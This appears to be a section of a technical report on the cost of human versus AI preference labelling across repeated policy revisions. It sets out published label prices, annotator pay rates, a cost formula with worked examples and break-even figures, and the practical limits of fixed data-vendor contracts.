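Repeating cases both within a session and weeks apart helps explain such changes. If a labeller is as inconsistent within a session as across weeks, the cause is probably inattention or a borderline case, and a majority vote among several labellers will help. If they are consistent within each session but answer differently a month later, they may have changed their reading of the rule. A vote could then settle on a reading that the policy's writers never intended, so the writers should decide the case and add it to the guideline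 as an example.

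## What the labels cost over several revisions

Human labels are usually the largest expense in a revision. Published prices for a single label range from 8 cents to more than $10, mainly because some tasks take much longer or need better-qualified people. A developer therefore needs a price for similar work before estimating the cost of a revision.

### Published prices

In 2023, Lee and colleagues used price lists to estimate that comparing two summaries costs $0.67 with a human annotator and $0.06 with an AI judge. Google Cloud's annotation service charged about $0.11 for every 50 words, and an annotator had to read 304 words per comparison. For the AI judge, they took GPT-4's price for an 830-token prompt and a 61-token explanation, then doubled it because they ran each comparison in both orders. The estimates leave out the cost of training annotators, hiring experts and setting up the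 judge. *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* (2024) and Sarr (2025), in *The Economics of Alignment*, both reuse the $0.67 figure, so they don't confirm it independently.

Other teams have also published prices. *HRLAIF* (2024), which proposes a way to train on AI feedback, gives prices in yuan for preference pairs. Three studies from 2026 cover simpler tasks. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* compares people and models at spotting hate speech in TikTok comments. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* covers identifying opinions about particular aspects of a subject, and *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* covers deciding whether "they" means one person or several. Lambert's textbook chapter *Synthetic Data & Distillation* gives rough current prices for preference data.

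| Date | Task | Human label | AI label | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Comparing two summaries | $0.67 | $0.06 | Lee and colleagues |
| 2024 | Comparing two responses, three annotators | ¥6.3 (about $0.90) | About ¥0.01 | *HRLAIF* |
| April 2026 | Hate speech | $0.083 | $0.001 | *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* |
| May 2026 | Opinions about aspects, three annotators | £0.41 (about $0.55) | $0.0025 to $0.36 | *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* |
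| November 2026 | Meaning of "they" | $0.41, or $0.93 if usable | – | *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* |
| 2026 | Preference data | $1 or more, sometimes over $10 per prompt | Under $0.01 | Lambert |

AI labels are usually at least ten times cheaper than human ones, but the price depends heavily on the model. The sentiment study allowed about 10,000 tokens per example. At that length, labeling an example would cost at most a quarter of a cent with a model on the researchers' own hardware and $0.36 with GPT-5.2 Pro, which is about two-thirds of the price of three human labels. An AI judge that rereads a long policy for every response could easily use as many tokens.

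The price of a human label can also leave out the cost of answers that the developer pays for but discards. The pronoun study paid all its crowdworkers but kept only some of their answers, which raised the price of 100 usable labels from $40.98 to $93.33. Local students cost $68.75 per 100 labels, which was more than the crowdworkers' initial price but less than their price per 100 usable labels.

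### Expert pay and the wider market

Many platforms pay by the hour, so the price of a label depends on how long it takes. The front page of the job board AITraining.jobs, *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, listed a median advertised rate of $50 an hour on 5 December 2026, with typical rates between $35 and $150. At $50 an hour, a five-minute comparison costs $4.17, before any fee to the company that manages the annotators.

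Specialists cost much more. According to a Bloomberg report relayed in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), recruiters advertised up to $120 an hour for software engineers, $170 for condensed matter physicists and $400 for attorneys. At that rate, five minutes of an attorney's time costs about $33. Rates for similar work also vary between platforms. For law, medicine and finance, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* found $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners.

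Much of this money pays for work other than preference labeling. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese news report about people who train AI systems, follows a writer called Katya who found work through the data company Mercor. She wrote questions that users might ask, ideal answers, and detailed criteria for judging an answer. Each task took hours. At $45 an hour, the starting rate in the advertisement that led her to Mercor, a three-hour task would cost $135, 27 times as much as a $5 comparison.

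Market-wide figures combine these kinds of work. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese AI labs spend about $500 million a year with US data-labelling firms. That total covers data-labelling services broadly. Some of these firms also sell reinforcement learning environments, simulated workplaces in which a model attempts tasks and receives feedback, and Forbes gave no separate amount for them. A developer cannot use such a total to budget for preference labels.

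### Whether human data cost more than computing

Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, estimate that human data cost about 3.1 times as much as computing in 2024. They added up the estimated revenue of large labelling companies, including Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor, and divided it by the computing cost of training leading models released that year, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B.

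The revenue in this ratio comes from all of the companies' customers and may include data for experiments and unreleased models. The computing cost covers only the final training run of each model, not earlier experiments or the cost of building data centres. If experiments used three times as much computing as the final runs, including them would lower the ratio to about 0.8. The estimate therefore shows that labelling had become a large expense, but not that AI companies spent more on it than on computing.

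Zhu and Kang also examine individual models, including MiniMax-M1, whose reinforcement learning used about 140,000 examples and cost about $500,000 in computing. If people had labelled these examples at $100 each, the data would have cost $14 million, or 28 times as much as the computing. The $100 is an assumption, not a price that MiniMax paid, but they point out that the data would still cost more than the computing at a tenth of that price. At $5 an example, the data would cost $700,000, or 40% more than the computing. At $0.67, it would cost about $94,000, less than a fifth of the computing cost.

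For DPO on human preference labels, however, the labels clearly cost more than the computing. Sarr estimates that one pass of DPO over 3,964 pairs costs $93 for a model with 70 billion parameters, at $2.50 per GPU-hour. At that rate, a pass over 20,000 pairs would cost about $470. Labeling those pairs would cost $13,400 at $0.67 per pair and $100,000 at $5 per pair. Reinforcement learning needs several times as much computing as DPO, but that computing would still cost less than the labels.

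### A formula for the total

The total cost of the first dataset and R later revisions is

$$C = Nh + R\,(sNh + jNa + Th + W + K)$$

The first term pays for the original human labels. The terms in brackets recur at every revision.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| N | Preference pairs in the collection | 20,000 |
| h | Price of a human label | $5 |
| R | Number of revisions | 5 |
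| s | Share of pairs that people label again | 7.5% |
| j | AI judgements per pair | 2 |
| a | Price of an AI judgement | $0.01 |
| T | Human labels in each test set | 500 |
| W | Writing the rules and testing the judge | Left out at first |
| K | Retraining | Left out at first |

The example uses the same number of pairs as the largest test of TRACE by Sen Sharma and colleagues. TRACE's judge makes up to two judgements per pair. The 7.5% is the share of pairs in the earlier sorting example in which both responses broke the new rules. Here, people choose between new responses to the prompts from those pairs. Sarr's figures imply that generating and judging new responses costs about 1.3 cents a pair, so the example leaves out this cost.

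The first dataset costs 20,000 × $5 = $100,000. Each revision then costs:

- 1,500 new human labels: $7,500
- 40,000 AI judgements: $400
- 500 test labels: $2,500

Five revisions at $10,400 each cost $52,000, which brings the total to $152,000. If people relabelled every pair instead, each revision would cost $100,000 and the total would be $600,000. That figure assumes full relabelling needs no separate test set, but someone would still have to check the new model's responses. Adding the same tests would raise the total to $612,500.

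Retraining adds little to these totals if each revision needs only one run. *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* gives a higher price for computing than Sarr does, $32.77 an hour for a machine with eight GPUs, or about $4.10 per GPU. At that rate, a DPO run on 20,000 pairs would cost about $770 for a 70-billion-parameter model, and five runs would cost $3,850. Ten trial runs at each revision would cost $38,500, slightly more than the $37,500 for new human labels. But full relabelling would require the same runs, so they don't affect the difference in cost between the two approaches.

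To find the share of relabelled pairs at which sorting stops being cheaper, set the cost of one sorted revision equal to the cost of relabelling everything. Leaving out W and K, the result is

$$s^* = 1 - \frac{T}{N} - \frac{ja}{h}$$

In the example, sorting is cheaper until people have to relabel about 97% of the pairs. The cost of the test set lowers this break-even point by 2.5 percentage points, and the cost of the AI judgements lowers it by 0.4. If both approaches included the cost of the same tests, the break-even point would be 99.6%.

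### The same calculation with other prices

The next table keeps the 20,000 pairs, five revisions, 500 test labels and 7.5% share, and changes only the prices. Lee and colleagues' $0.06 covers two calls to the judge, so each judgement costs $0.03. The attorney row assumes five minutes per comparison.

| Source of prices | Human label | AI judgement | Full relabelling | Sorting | Break-even share |
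|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, 2023 | $0.67 | $0.03 | $80,400 | $26,100 | 88.5% |
| Lambert, lower price | $1 | $0.01 | $120,000 | $32,000 | 95.5% |
| Lambert, higher price | $10 | $0.01 | $1,200,000 | $302,000 | 97.3% |
| Attorneys at $400 an hour, GPT-5.2 Pro | $33.33 | $0.36 | $4,000,000 | $1,072,000 | 95.3% |
| Crowd sentiment labels, GPT-5.2 Pro | $0.55 | $0.36 | $66,000 | $88,500 | None |

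Sorting costs about a quarter to a third as much as full relabelling in every row but the last. In that row, two AI judgements cost $0.72 per pair, which is more than labels from three people, so relabelling everything is cheaper. The low human price comes from a much simpler task than applying a written policy, and this combination of prices is unlikely in practice. If the developer ran a model on its own hardware at $0.0025 per judgement, sorting would cost only $17,000.

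A grader like OpenAI's rule-based one needs more AI judgements but fewer human labels. If it checks six statements about each response, or twelve per pair, at one cent per check, the checks cost $2,400 per revision. If no compliant response exists, a language model writes one, so people don't have to compare new responses. With 500 human labels to test the grader and another 500 to test the trained model, a revision costs $7,400. The total over five revisions, including the first dataset, is $137,000, compared with $152,000 for sorting.

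An expensive grader would nearly eliminate the saving. If each judgement cost $0.36, the twelve per pair would cost $86,400 per revision, and the total would be $557,000, almost as much as having people relabel everything. Asking about all six statements in one call would cut the total to about $197,000 if each call still cost $0.36, but the answers would probably be less accurate. Writing a separate rubric for every prompt adds another expense. Lambert notes that developers often reduce it by starting from a general rubric for each subject area.

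### What the result depends on

The total cost depends most on the share of pairs that people relabel. If people in the worked example labelled all 5,500 pairs that the judge flagged in the earlier sorting example, instead of 1,500, the total would rise from $152,000 to $252,000. Doubling the price of AI judgements would add only $2,000. In *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs*, human labels also account for more than 99% of the cost of about $0.10 per example, although the method uses them for only 15% of the data.

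Better ways of choosing which labels to send to people are therefore worth more than cheaper AI judgements. *Trace-Aware Routing for Cost-Effective Human–AI Collaborative Labeling* proposes monitoring an AI judge while it reasons and calling in a person at the earliest point where a review is needed. This can save computing and prevent wrong labels, but in the worked example all the AI judgements account for less than 4% of the cost of each revision, so almost any useful saving would have to come from fewer unnecessary human reviews.

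Testing can also cost more than in the example. A developer who wanted 500 labels for each of five changed rules would need 2,500 labels per revision, which would add $50,000 over five revisions.

Staff time matters most when labels are cheap. Suppose that writing and testing the judge's instructions takes 80 hours more than preparing instructions for annotators. At $120 an hour, the extra time costs $9,600 per revision. With $5 labels, this lowers the break-even share from 97% to about 88%. With $0.67 labels, it lowers the share from 88.5% to about 17%, because relabelling the whole collection costs only $13,400. A small team with cheap labels and infrequent revisions could reasonably decide not to build a judge.

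For most developers, though, sorting is so much cheaper that the decision depends on whether its labels are good enough. Full human relabelling costs $89,600 more per revision in the example, and nobody has measured what developers would gain from it. The TRACE comparison can't measure this gain, because GPT-4o also does the full relabelling in the published code.

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is noisy but has little bias, while AI data has little noise but more bias. Paying for more annotators can reduce noise. If three annotators are each right 85% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority vote is right about 94% of the time, at three times the price. Asking an AI judge the same question again does less to correct a rule it consistently misapplies. When Lee and colleagues averaged 16 samples of an AI judge's reasoning instead of using one, its agreement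 with human preferences fell from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%.

Improving the judge's instructions or procedure is a better use of the money. In *HRLAIF*, a multi-stage labelling process cost ¥0.35 per prompt instead of ¥0.32 and raised accuracy on mathematics from 55.6% to 80.0%. Lee and colleagues found that giving a judge more detailed instructions and having it reason before answering raised its agreement with people only from 76.1% to 78.0%, yet people preferred the resulting model's summaries 59% of the time. A developer who has saved tens of thousands of dollars on labels can afford to spend a few hundred more on a better judge.

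### Delay, wasted batches and fixed contracts

The formula assumes that a developer can buy any number of labels at any time, but Lambert's *Preference Data* describes a market that often works differently. A small contract with a data company might cost about $500,000 and deliver labels in weekly batches over six weeks. The developer and the company use the early batches to settle the instructions and find quality problems, so the developer can expect to throw out a larger share of them than of later ones. Teams hope the data will improve their model by the fourth or fifth week.

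At $5 a label, $500,000 buys 100,000 labels. If the six batches were equal and the first two were unusable, about 67,000 labels would remain, at an effective cost of $7.50 each. The contract's size is a bigger problem for a developer who sorts old pairs and needs only 2,000 human labels per revision, worth $10,000. A new contract of this size for each of five revisions would cost $2.5 million, and most of the labels would be unnecessary.

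A small team of regular annotators would suit this developer better. At five minutes each, 2,000 labels take about 167 hours, or roughly a month of one person's time, and cost about $8,300 at $50 an hour. The same people could also keep applying the written policy between revisions, so they would need less training when it changes.

Large contracts are also hard to stop or postpone. Data companies plan their workforces weeks or months ahead, and Lambert says buyers have to reserve mathematics and coding annotators weeks in advance. If a developer changed an important rule halfway through a $500,000 contract, $250,000 of labels would still be on the way, and annotators would need new instructions before continuing. Teams sometimes have to keep collecting comparisons from models they no longer trust. Data that doesn't fit an existing training process can also go stale before anyone uses it.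 Lambert thinks companies probably waste millions of dollars on preference data in this way and treats it as a normal cost of the business.

Data companies often discount the first batches to attract customers, so the price of a trial can understate the cost of later revisions. Some companies have delivered what they promised only after customers threatened legal or financial action. New customers may also have to wait, because companies prioritize well-known customers and those with large budgets.

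Freelance platforms let buyers stop work much more quickly. In 凤凰网's report, Katya's project paused two days after she started, and a manager cancelled it a few days later. With her next offer, she was asked to join a training call 45 minutes after signing the contract. This flexibility saves the buyer money but leaves workers without a dependable income. It can also raise the developer's costs at the next revision if annotators who knew the written policy have found other work.

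The time needed to collect labels may matter more than their price. Relabelling 20,000 pairs at five minutes each takes about 1,670 hours, or about two weeks for 40 annotators working 20 hours a week, not counting training or quality checks. The same team could produce the 2,000 labels needed for sorting with each annotator working just over four hours. A developer who revised the rules as often as OpenAI revises its Model Spec could spend much of the time between revisions waiting for a six-week contract to finish. Until the new labels arrive and retraining ends, the model in use may still follow the old rules. If an old rule leads it to give dangerous advice, the developer would have good reason to choose the faster method even at a higher price.
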